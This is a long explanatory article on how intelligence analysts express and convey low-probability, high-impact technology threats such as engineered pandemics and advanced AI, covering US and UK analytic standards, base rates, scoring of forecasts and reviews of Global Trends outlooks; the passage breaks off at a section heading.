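# How intelligence analysts communicate low-probability, high-impact technology threats to policymakers

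## Background: who warns whom, and in what terms

Intelligence analysts are government specialists who study foreign powers, armed groups and dangerous technologies, and write judgements about them for policymakers. Most of those judgements concern events that are already happening or are likely to happen. A small part concerns events that are unlikely but would do enormous harm, such as a terrorist group building a virus that spreads worldwide, a rival state breaking the encryption that protects banks and armies, or people losing control of an advanced AI system. Analysts describe such threats as low-probability and high-impact. How to tell a president or a minister about them is an old problem, and intelligence services have written rules for parts of it.

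### What analysts write and who reads it

Analysts rarely collect secrets themselves. They combine reports from officers who recruit agents and intercept messages with open material such as news, scientific papers and company statements. Work that draws on all of these is called "all-source". The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes all-source assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, distinguishes analysis, which means finding pieces of information and fitting them together, from assessment, which means describing the whole picture when some information is missing and explaining why it matters to the person who has to decide. The organisation also writes most of the assessments that the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials from across government, reviews and endorses with the aim of giving ministers an agreed view.

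The United States divides intelligence work among more than a dozen agencies. The Director of National Intelligence heads them, and the director's office (ODNI) coordinates what they write. The President's Daily Brief is a top-secret summary that ODNI delivers to the president and a few others the president chooses. The number of recipients has grown and shrunk over six decades, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President’s daily dose of intelligence*, and Donald Trump reportedly reduced it again in 2025. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' formal joint judgement on one large question. The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts inside ODNI, oversees its drafting.

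ODNI must by law give Congress an Annual Threat Assessment each year, surveying dangers to the country, and the assessment has a public version. The director presents it on behalf of the intelligence agencies. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee that the judgements were the intelligence community's and not her personal views.

### Likelihood, severity, confidence and expected loss

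People who argue about an unlikely threat often turn out to be arguing about different quantities. Suppose analysts are considering whether someone will release an engineered virus by the end of 2035, and suppose they judge that there is a 2 percent chance of it. That figure is the likelihood: the analyst's probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Suppose also that the release would kill a million people. That is the severity, the harm the event would do if it happened. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity:

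0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 deaths

A more ordinary danger over the same years is a run of industrial accidents that has an 80 percent chance of happening and would kill 25,000 people.

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | 2% | 1,000,000 deaths | 20,000 deaths | Low |
| Industrial accidents | 80% | 25,000 deaths | 20,000 deaths | High |

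The two threats have equal expected losses but differ in almost every other way. A government will probably see a return on the money it spends preparing for the accidents, whereas preparing for the virus will probably bring no visible return, even though the money may have been well spent.

Analytic confidence, in the last column, is a rating of how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood judgement is. Readers can easily mistake it for a second probability. Astronomers have tracked large asteroids for decades, so they can give a very small likelihood of impact with high confidence. The 2 percent estimate for the virus might rest on one disputed experiment and the opinions of a few biologists. A single new report could change it to 0.2 percent or 10 percent, which would change the expected loss to 2,000 or 100,000 deaths. Confidence is not used in calculating the expected loss, but readers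 can use it to judge how far to trust the result.

The example also simplifies severity. A real release could kill a hundred people or a hundred million. A proper calculation of expected loss multiplies each possible death toll by its likelihood and adds up the results, and the worst outcomes can account for most of the total even though they are the least likely. The US and UK rule books, discussed below, set procedures for stating likelihood and confidence, but neither has a scale for severity or a method for calculating expected loss. Analysts therefore describe the harm in prose, and readers who want an expected loss have to work it out in their heads.

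Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat early enough for policy to change. A commander who learns that missiles will arrive tonight has received tactical warning. Strategic warning of a technology threat may have to come years in advance, because governments need that long to replace an encryption system or build vaccine factories.

### Why unlikely technology threats are hard to convey

An analyst who warns of a coup can cite hundreds of earlier coups, but one who warns of an engineered pandemic that could kill millions has no precedent to cite. A short record without such a disaster is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Thirty years without one would be slightly more likely than not if the chance were 2 percent a year, and would also be expected if it were one in a million. The analyst therefore has to argue from how such a pandemic could happen and from expert opinion, and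 a sceptical reader can fairly ask why those experts deserve belief.

Much of the evidence is held outside government. Satellites can count missile silos, but the people who know most about an advanced AI model or a new method of gene synthesis often work for the company that made it. In a directive on analysis described in FAS's *New IC Directive on Intelligence*, ODNI conceded that its agencies "will seldom have the requisite depth and breadth of expertise" to answer everything their readers ask, and said they must build ties with business, universities and think tanks. But outside experts have their own interests. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation or play it up to advertise its product's power, and an analyst without access to the laboratory will struggle to tell which.

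Long time horizons make it even harder to get policymakers' attention. Officials have budgets and elections to think about, and a catastrophe that might happen in 2035 competes with a war that might resume this month. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". Its chapter on technological challenges, which covers AI and quantum computing, fills two pages of a document more than thirty pages long.

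Policymakers also have little time for each subject, since a daily briefing covers several and each gets only minutes. The American government therefore tells its analysts to put the main message first, and the British government tells its analysts to provide a set of "Key Judgements". This is good advice for most subjects but awkward for an unlikely catastrophe. The main message is that the event will probably not happen, but the analyst is writing because it would be terrible if it did, and the qualifications that reconcile these points tend to appear further down the page.

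Policymakers can misread a warning about an unlikely but severe threat in two ways. They may round a 2 percent probability down to zero and ignore the warning, or they may focus on the million possible deaths, forget the low probability and order something drastic, such as a crash programme, a ban or perhaps a war. ODNI cautioned against both mistakes in the foreword to its 2026 threat assessment. It urged care about assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States, but also urged readers not to underrate the threats that do.

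Later events rarely show whether an official underreacted or overreacted to a warning. If analysts correctly estimate a 2 percent chance that a virus will appear within a decade, there is still a 98 percent chance that it won't. If it doesn't, an official who ignored the warning looks wise and one who spent billions looks foolish. So a fair judgement of either official has to start from what the analysts knew and wrote at the time, and from whether the response was in proportion to it.

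### Two rule books and the failures behind them

The American rules grew out of two intelligence failures. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies did not share information they held about the plotters. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) quotes early leaders of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence who recalled that the two errors had a "snowball effect" on the politics of reform. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of director and made someone in the director's office responsible for ensuring that finished analysis was objective, timely and independent of politics.

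The analytic standards are mainly a response to the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf, a former ODNI ombudsman, traces the concern with analytic quality to the presidential commission on that failure, and the concern with information sharing to the 9/11 Commission. ODNI issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. James Clapper, then the director, signed the present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. Technical amendments since then have strengthened the role of an ombudsman for analysts' complaints and required yearly training.

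Directive 203 binds every part of the US intelligence community and exempts only information that belongs purely to law enforcement. Agency heads must ensure that their analysts' work complies, and must run programmes to check it. The directive sets five broad standards, the last of which contains nine rules of craft, including a probability scale that ties set words to percentages. Under another of these rules, analysts should always weigh plausible alternatives to their main judgement, which ODNI considers especially important when "low probability events could produce high-impact results".

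In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry into the intelligence on Iraqi weapons asked the government to consider making analysis a specialism with a proper career structure. The government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005. The head and their team are part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation and set standards for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government.

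The current British text is the Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, March 2025). It is much shorter than Directive 203, and individual organisations may add to it. Under a clause close to the American one, analysts should test differing hypotheses systematically when an unlikely outcome would have a high impact, and should record that they have done so. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the standards apply to everyone in the profession who does all-source assessment, whatever their department or subject.

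Curlee and Feinberg call the effect of Directive 203 modest. They write that it made the work of different agencies easier to compare, but that its ideas were not drastically different from those in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, often called the father of intelligence analysis. Curlee draws on twenty years as a CIA analyst, though the article is highly critical of ODNI. Both rule books are also limited in that they govern the people who write warnings but do not oblige a president or a minister to read them.

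### Informing policy without advocating it

The two governments agree most closely that analysts should inform policy, not argue for it. Under Directive 203, assessments must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of an agenda or a policy viewpoint. The British standard of independence uses nearly the same words, and PHIA adds that analysts must resist pressure, deliberate or not, to mould their work to a desired conclusion.

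Analysts can still say a good deal without recommending policy. American analysts should address the implications of their findings and the factors that affect opportunities for action. An analyst may therefore write that screening orders for synthetic DNA would make an engineered virus harder to build, and may estimate by how much, but policymakers decide whether to pass a screening law. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to lower the risk of being wrong, so the rule against recommending policy doesn't justify staying silent about an unlikely catastrophe. In Britain, an assessment body may write without a request from any reader, and PHIA gives early warning as the main reason to do so.

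The rule that analysts keep policy preferences out of their estimates is hardest to follow with low-probability, high-impact threats. An analyst who thinks a 2 percent chance of a million deaths calls for urgent action will be tempted to write "a real and growing possibility" and leave out the number. The reader then cannot separate the estimate from the analyst's policy preference. James Joyner, who teaches military officers, argues in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) that policymakers have every right to accept risks, but that doing so without the best available information is reckless. On that view, the analyst provides the 2 percent estimate and the policymaker decides whether the risk is tolerable. The drawback is that when a policymaker dismisses a well-founded warning, the analyst can only restate it, sharpen it or add evidence.

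Policymakers also put pressure on analysts, and in Washington they have done so a lot lately. Curlee and Feinberg report that in May 2025 Gabbard removed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council after he refused to rethink an assessment that undercut the administration's case about a Venezuelan gang. Joyner quotes an account in *The Atlantic* of an internal CIA survey in which significantly more employees reported worrying about political influence on analysis than before Trump's return, though it is unclear how many answered. The CIA has also withdrawn or revised 19 of its own reports. The agency describes this as removing bias, but The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* reports that several former officials question the grounds for the changes.

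The offices that produce joint warnings have also shrunk. The council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and by July 2026 ODNI had little more than half the staff it had in January 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Supporters of the cuts, including some former intelligence officials, say the office had grown far beyond what Congress intended. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 but has since resumed work on some. Jay Clayton, who became ODNI's director in August 2026, is asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

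Clayton's position puts unusual strain on the rule against advocacy. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump also made him the White House's lead official on AI, heading a group that is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He now oversees the analysts who judge how dangerous AI could become while leading a policy effort to stay ahead in building it. To preserve neutrality, Directive 203 bars the ombudsman who protects analysts' objectivity from holding any other post in ODNI, but it sets no comparable limit on the director.

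## Turning a vague threat into a question with a probability

Many warnings about technology contain no estimate, and without one analysts have nothing to keep separate from their policy preferences. "Terrorists could exploit advances in biology" is true whether the chance is one in three or one in a million, and no later event could prove it wrong. To give a minister something to weigh, the analyst has to describe an event that will either happen or not by a certain date, and then find the best available grounds for estimating its probability.

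### Defining the event

Two careful readers could disagree about whether the forecast "Someone will release an engineered virus by the end of 2035" had come true. They might disagree about whether to count an accidental leak from a laboratory or a release that made nobody ill, or even about whether the virus was engineered. Scientists and governments argued for years about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from.

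A better version would be "By 31 December 2035, a virus altered or built in a laboratory will have killed at least a million people, whether it was released by accident or on purpose." The analyst should also name the judges, perhaps a panel of virologists for the virus's origin and the World Health Organization for the death toll.

The probability depends on both the threshold and the date. An outbreak is more likely to kill at least 10,000 people than at least a million. A 2 percent chance over ten years is about 0.2 percent a year, so a reader who mistakes the ten-year figure for a yearly one will overstate the risk tenfold.

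Intelligence services often define events too loosely. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,943 forecasts by Canadian government analysts with what happened. About 20 percent had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had not described the event precisely enough. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and excluded 1,609, mainly because of imprecise language.

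The wording of a precise question can still bias the answer. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes an experiment in which some national security officials estimated the chance that a statement was true and others the chance that its opposite was true. For example, some estimated the chance that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions the sum averaged 110 percent. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, suspects that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. An analyst estimating the chance that an engineered virus will kill a million people by 2035 can guard against this by also estimating the chance that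 none will, and checking that the two figures add up to 100 percent.

### Finding a base rate, or admitting there is none

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened. It gives the analyst a starting figure that doesn't depend on how vivid the threat is.

According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the American assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion lacked a base rate. At the time, eight of the world's 194 countries, about 4 percent, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the share to 13 percent, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to 17 percent.

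None of these figures would have settled the question. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which was a good reason to estimate higher, and the share of countries that hold such weapons differs from the chance that a particular country has restarted a programme. But if the analysts had started from 17 percent, they would have had to explain what evidence moved them to near certainty. The base rate also depends heavily on the comparison group, quadrupling between the first and the last, so an analyst should try several and say which one the estimate rests on.

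An engineered virus that kills a million people has no base rate, and the analyst should say so. Natural pandemics, laboratory leaks and failed attempts at biological terrorism can each help the analyst estimate the probability of some of the steps that would lead to that harm.

A clean record does at least set a ceiling on the risk, though usually a high one. If an event has a chance *p* of happening in each independent case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 percent, this falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 299:

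0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

It takes about 300 independent cases with no event to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. ("Confidence" here is a statistical term, unrelated to analytic confidence.) Dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit. Thirty years without an event give a limit of roughly 10 percent a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Three hundred years would lower it to 1 percent, but only if the danger had stayed the same throughout. That condition fails for genetically engineered viruses, because gene editing did not exist 300 years ago.

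### Breaking the path to harm into steps

When there is no base rate, analysts usually describe the steps by which the harm could happen, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The figures below are invented and concern a deliberate attack by a group.

| Step by the end of 2035 | Chance, given the steps before | Running product |
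|---|---|---|
| A group sets out to build and release a deadly virus | 60% | 60% |
| It obtains the materials and the skilled people | 50% | 30% |
| It makes a virus that spreads and kills as intended | 30% | 9% |
| It releases the virus before anyone stops it | 60% | 5.4% |
| The outbreak kills at least a million people | 40% | 2.2% |

The analyst should then vary each figure to see how much the result changes. Suppose experts agree that the probability of the first step is between 50 and 70 percent. Across that range, the result changes only from 1.8 to 2.5 percent. If they disagree about the third step, with some at 5 percent and others at 60, the result ranges from 0.4 to 4.3 percent. The analyst now knows where new evidence would be most useful, and can tell the reader that the estimate depends mainly on how hard it is to make the virus.

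Small errors matter more when they all lean the same way, because the probabilities are multiplied. Five steps at 50 percent each give 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Five steps at 70 percent give 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Few analysts could justify choosing 50 percent over 70 for any one step, yet making that choice for all five changes the answer more than fivefold. Ten steps at 70 percent give less than 3 percent, so a sceptic can make almost any threat look negligible by splitting the path into enough steps and setting each probability slightly too low.

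The product also covers only the path that the analyst thought of. The event as defined includes accidental escapes, but the table covers only deliberate attacks. A government laboratory might leak a modified virus, or a lone scientist might do what the table assumes takes a group. If there were three independent paths, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to the event, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9 percent. That total would still leave out any paths that analysts haven't thought of, so it is likely to be too low if the estimates for the known paths are sound.

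The hardest mistake to spot is treating steps as independent when they aren't. Suppose a group must complete five steps. Half of the groups that might try are competent and have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 10 percent chance. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of group to expect might put every step at 50 percent, multiply, and get 3 percent. The correct answer is about 30 percent, because competent groups make up half of the total and get through all five steps 59 percent of the time.

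The analyst forgot that success at one step is evidence about the next. A group that has managed the first step is probably competent, so the right estimate is 82 percent for the second step and about 90 percent for each later one. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. For instance, buying a lot of laboratory equipment makes a group easier for the police to find.

### How accurate analysts' forecasts are

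Whether such estimates deserve any trust depends partly on how well analysts forecast in general. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average the score over many forecasts. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

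The best evidence about real intelligence work comes from Canada. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities, from 0/10 to 10/10, to the forecasts in internal drafts of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014) were able to score 1,514 of these forecasts. The analysts' probabilities were on the right side of 50 percent for 94 percent of them, and the average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. The analysts were somewhat underconfident: events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. This underconfidence was greater on the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

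For a low-probability, high-impact threat the study is less comforting. The lowest probability that the analysts could give, short of zero, was one in ten, so nobody can tell from their forecasts whether they could distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 0.5 percent one. Mandel and Barnes also worked out how to correct the analysts' underconfidence. The version they designed for practical use, which kept to the points on the analysts' own scale, turned every forecast of 1/10 into 0. It made the forecasts more accurate as a set, but an agency that applied it to warnings of catastrophe would delete them. (The two researchers did advise other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first.)

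The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, comes a little closer to testing forecasts in the bottom band (up to about 5 percent) of an official probability scale. Of the 2,013 forecasts that could be scored, those at 5 percent or below, or at 95 percent or above, were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Overall, the analysts again forecast well and were again underconfident.

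Forecasters in other services look less skilled, though the studies of them are smaller. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, scored 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces and found an average Brier score of 0.185. Events that the trainees gave even odds happened only 28 percent of the time, which suggests that some trainees wrote "50-50" when they meant "I don't know". Assessments that better met the American analytic standards in Directive 203 tended to have better scores, but the link was modest.

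In the United States, Stastny and Lehner studied 99 forecasts in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. Friedman describes the forecasts as poorly calibrated on the whole, meaning that the stated probabilities did not closely match how often the events occurred. But the reports expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers had to rely on people's readings of what probabilities the words implied. A reply to the study, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputes that those readings were reliable. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, point out that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so most could not contribute figures of their own.

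Friedman's own results are much worse than the Canadian ones. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them students at staff colleges, and collected 63,130 judgements. Most concerned facts he could check at once, and the rest were predictions. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they gave it a 10 percent chance, it was true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. Among officials who answered in words, statements they called a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time.

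The two sets of evidence probably conflict because they measure different things. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, and managers and colleagues checked their work. The officials Friedman studied gave quick answers on a wide range of subjects, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition, which policymakers often rely on when they read a warning.

Friedman's surveys must have contained many true statements, but very few imaginable catastrophes ever happen, so we also shouldn't conclude that 12 percent of the catastrophes analysts call remote will happen. For the same reason, his advice to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40 percent than 10 may improve officials' answers to his surveys, but it would be absurd for an engineered pandemic.

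Brief training can improve forecasts. In Friedman's experiment, officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers.

Longer studies come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in base rates, averaging and common biases. Over four years, with roughly 200 to 400 forecasters in each year's comparison, the trained groups' Brier scores were 6 to 12 percent better than those of the untrained groups. In the fourth year, trained forecasters also marked which principles they had used. Those who used comparison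 classes, the groups of similar cases that supply a base rate, had the best scores. Thinking about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" made no clear difference.

The training also reduced overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. Untrained people working alone were 4.3 percentage points more confident than their accuracy justified. Training cut this gap to 2.0 points, and trained people who worked in teams had a gap of 0.7 points. But when forecasters said they were certain, they were right only 84 percent of the time.

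IARPA left out events that it thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening, because it considered them too easy. The evidence that the training works therefore comes from questions quite unlike the one about the virus.

### Why forecasts of rare events can hardly be scored

IARPA's choice made sense for a tournament, since questions about rare events are a poor test of who is good at forecasting. If one analyst gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and another gives it 0.01 percent, the first analyst's expected loss is a hundred times the second's for any given severity, yet their Brier scores will be almost the same.

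The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*). With the sign of the logarithmic score reversed, so that lower is better under both rules, the two analysts' penalties are as follows.

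| Outcome and rule | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| No event, Brier | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| No event, logarithmic | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| Event, Brier | 0.9801 | 0.9998 |
| Event, logarithmic | 4.61 | 9.21 |

If one analyst gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it happens, both get almost the same penalty under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the second analyst's penalty is twice the first's, and a forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare events. But if the catastrophe doesn't happen, the second analyst scores better under both rules.

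An analyst who underestimates the chance of a rare event will usually score better than one who gets it right, because the event usually doesn't happen. Suppose one analyst gives each of 100 independent threats a 1 percent chance, which is correct, and another gives each a 0.01 percent chance. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the events will happen, and the second analyst will then have the better record. With 300 threats, the chance of this is still about 5 percent. No intelligence service has 300 independent technology catastrophes to forecast, and it could not wait for the results if it did. An agency that promoted analysts on their scores over a few years would reward them for rounding small risks down to zero.

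Statisticians have tried to design better scoring rules. MacKay describes one under which earthquake forecasters lose a share of their pay equal to the probability they state, plus a logarithmic penalty if the earthquake comes. That gives them a reason to be honest about small risks, but nobody can judge their skill until there have been some earthquakes. Forecasts of severity are also hard to score. When an analyst gives a range of possible death tolls, the worst outcomes matter most, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) concludes that proper scoring rules cannot assess that end of the range.

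Simulations can make up for the shortage of real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building computer game and replayed it 1,000 times from the same point, counting how often each disaster or other event occurred. This gave them something close to the true probability, which can't be measured this way in the real world. They then asked 24 AI models to forecast 940 events that occurred in 5 percent of replays or fewer. The true chances averaged 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. More capable models overestimated less. The experiment shows little about how human analysts would judge a new technology, because the models had little time to reason and the game's disasters follow fixed rules, but it does show how much repetition it takes to check a 1 percent forecast properly.

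Policymakers also cannot safely rely on the experts with the best record on ordinary questions to estimate the risk of catastrophe. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of a large tournament on threats to humanity's survival, found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how large they thought those threats were.

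Agencies can, however, score estimates for some of the steps. These estimates often fall between 10 and 90 percent, the range in which the Canadian analysts and the Good Judgment volunteers showed skill. Related questions may also have answers within a year or two. An analyst of engineered viruses could, for example, forecast whether most gene-synthesis companies will be screening their orders by the end of 2028. A good record on twenty or thirty such questions would be a reason to trust the analyst's view of how easily a group could get its materials. It would be a much weaker reason to trust the analyst's estimate of whether an outbreak would kill a million people, or to assume that the analyst had considered every path.

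## How well long-range outlooks have foreseen technology

Almost all the evidence that analysts forecast well concerns events a few months or years away. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for a grant-making foundation, reports that most questions in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. Strategic warning of a technology threat may have to come ten or twenty years ahead. Governments have published outlooks at that range for decades, and some of their forecasts can now be checked because the dates they covered have passed.

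### Why Global Trends used scenarios

Between 1997 and 2021 the National Intelligence Council published seven editions of *Global Trends*, an unclassified outlook for each new or returning administration. *Global Trends 2015* (2000) took fifteen months to prepare. The work began with two workshops on what drives global change, followed by about a dozen conferences with universities, think tanks and contractors on subjects including the information revolution and future threat technologies. Analysts from several agencies wrote the draft, outside scholars criticised it, and the council took responsibility for the conclusions.

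The council had fairly high confidence in its judgements about population and natural resources, because it could extend existing trends. It called its judgements about science and technology more speculative, because they depended on decisions that governments and societies had yet to make. Science and technology was also one of eight subjects that the council found "too tough to call with any confidence or precision".

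The 2000 edition therefore ended with four alternative futures, and the 2021 edition had five. In the 2021 foreword, the National Intelligence Council wrote that its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040" but to help readers prepare for several possible ones. Giving a likelihood for a whole scenario would also be of little use to a policymaker, because the chances of its many parts, like those of the steps on a path to harm, multiply to a very small number.

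The drawback of scenarios is that nobody can score them for accuracy. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, a 2010 study from the National Academies, defends such forecasts on the grounds that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That is reasonable if the aim is to make officials think. But to judge how far to trust the council's view of technology, a reader needs statements that could have turned out false, and the editions contain some.

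### Checking the 2000 edition

*Global Trends 2015* is a good edition to check because its target year was eleven years ago. The table compares some of its statements about technology with what had happened by 2015.

| What the council wrote in 2000 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held devices and large numbers of cheap, low-altitude satellites could bring wireless internet access everywhere | Smartphones spread across the world, but companies began launching the big satellite networks only in 2019 | Half right |
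| China's ability to control the content of information would probably fall sharply | China greatly expanded its internet censorship | Wrong |
| Advances in biotechnology would spur the development of retinal implants | European and American regulators had approved one by 2013 | Right |
| New drugs would cure some enduring diseases and counter antibiotic resistance | Pills that cure hepatitis C reached patients, but resistance kept growing | Half right |
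| New materials would be smart, multifunctional and customisable | Almost any new product would fit | Too vague to score |
| Nanomaterials could revolutionise chemical labelling by 2015 | "Could" is compatible with any outcome | Too vague to score |

The council was right that information technology would matter more than almost anything else, but its chapter on science and technology left out AI. In 2012, three years before the end of the forecast period, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom that led to today's AI systems. A reader who checked only the council's statements would miss this omission.

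An overlooked technology can also upset forecasts on other subjects, including population, where the council had the most confidence in its forecasts. The council expected AIDS to cut South Africa's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million by 2015. The actual figure was about 55 million, partly because cheap antiretroviral drugs kept people alive.

The council sometimes graded the likelihood of its weapons forecasts. It wrote that, barring major political or economic changes, the states able to strike the United States by 2015 would include Russia, China, "most likely North Korea, probably Iran, and possibly Iraq". North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, Iran had not tested one by 2015, and the 2003 invasion removed the Iraqi government. The council got the order right and the timing slightly wrong, which is a respectable result, but three judgements are too few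 to measure calibration.

Its warning about weapons of mass destruction was much less useful. The council wrote that the likelihood of their use against the United States or its forces would increase over the period, but didn't say how likely it was already or how likely it would become. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans the following year. Still, neither one attack nor fifteen years without any could show whether the likelihood had risen.

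In the 2000 edition, the council listed what it had changed since 1997, gave biotechnology more weight and admitted that it had not foreseen the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. But it described these changes in general terms and did not count how many of its earlier statements had come true.

### Later American and British outlooks

ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust* recalls that the council had warned in its 2017 edition that a disease could spread worldwide and damage economies. COVID-19 arrived within three years. This is the best-known success of the series, though it doesn't show what governments did with such warnings.

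By 2021 the National Intelligence Council was treating technology as more predictable. Its *Global Trends 2040* lists technology as one of four "structural forces", alongside population, the environment and economics. *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* defines these forces as trends that are "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". Yet the technology chapter opens by warning that timelines are uncertain and that it is hard to see how basic science will lead to a useful application.

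The chapter has less than two pages on AI. The council expected AI to transform almost all industries by 2040, disrupt employment and strengthen armies that adopted it. It also mentioned faked videos and the risk of unintended escalation in war. These statements look sound so far, but they are too broad to indicate much about timing. The section does not mention chatbots or language models. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent prose, in 2020, and it released ChatGPT in 2022.

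A diagram in the chapter includes the label "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that could match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn. The council was being honest, but the label gave policymakers nothing to plan with. AI researchers had already given probabilities for similar events in surveys. The council could have quoted those estimates and explained how little confidence they deserved.

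The council cited estimates that the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that send and receive data, would grow from 10 billion objects in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. This was one of the few figures with a near deadline. Widely used industry counts for 2025 were roughly 20 billion. However, the same page of the chapter puts the number of networked devices in 2020 at more than 20 billion, which suggests that the two figures rest on different definitions, and nobody can say exactly how wrong the forecast was without knowing which objects to count.

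The chapter's main figure for biotechnology has a similar problem. The council wrote that biotechnology could affect 20 percent of global economic activity by 2040. It started from an American estimate of about 5 percent of the economy and European estimates, based on a broader definition, of up to 10 percent. Someone checking the forecast in 2040 could judge it right or wrong depending on how they defined "affect."

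In 2008 the council also published *Disruptive Civil Technologies*, a report on six technologies that could alter American power by 2025: the Internet of Things, service robots, energy storage, biofuels and bio-based chemicals, clean coal, and ways of slowing ageing. Connected devices and better batteries did become important, but clean coal did not, and very few coal-fired power stations capture their carbon. AI was not one of the six, although useful service robots would depend on it. Because the report listed technologies that could matter and gave no likelihoods, it is fairer to judge it by what it left out than by what it included.

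The UK's Ministry of Defence publishes a similar outlook, Global Strategic Trends, looking about thirty years ahead. In the 2007 edition, the ministry suggested that by 2035 an information chip could be wired directly to a user's brain. Companies have since implanted chips that let a few paralysed people control computers, so the idea was plausible. But the ministry's "could" again covers everything from a laboratory trial to a consumer product.

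### What studies of technology forecasts count as correct

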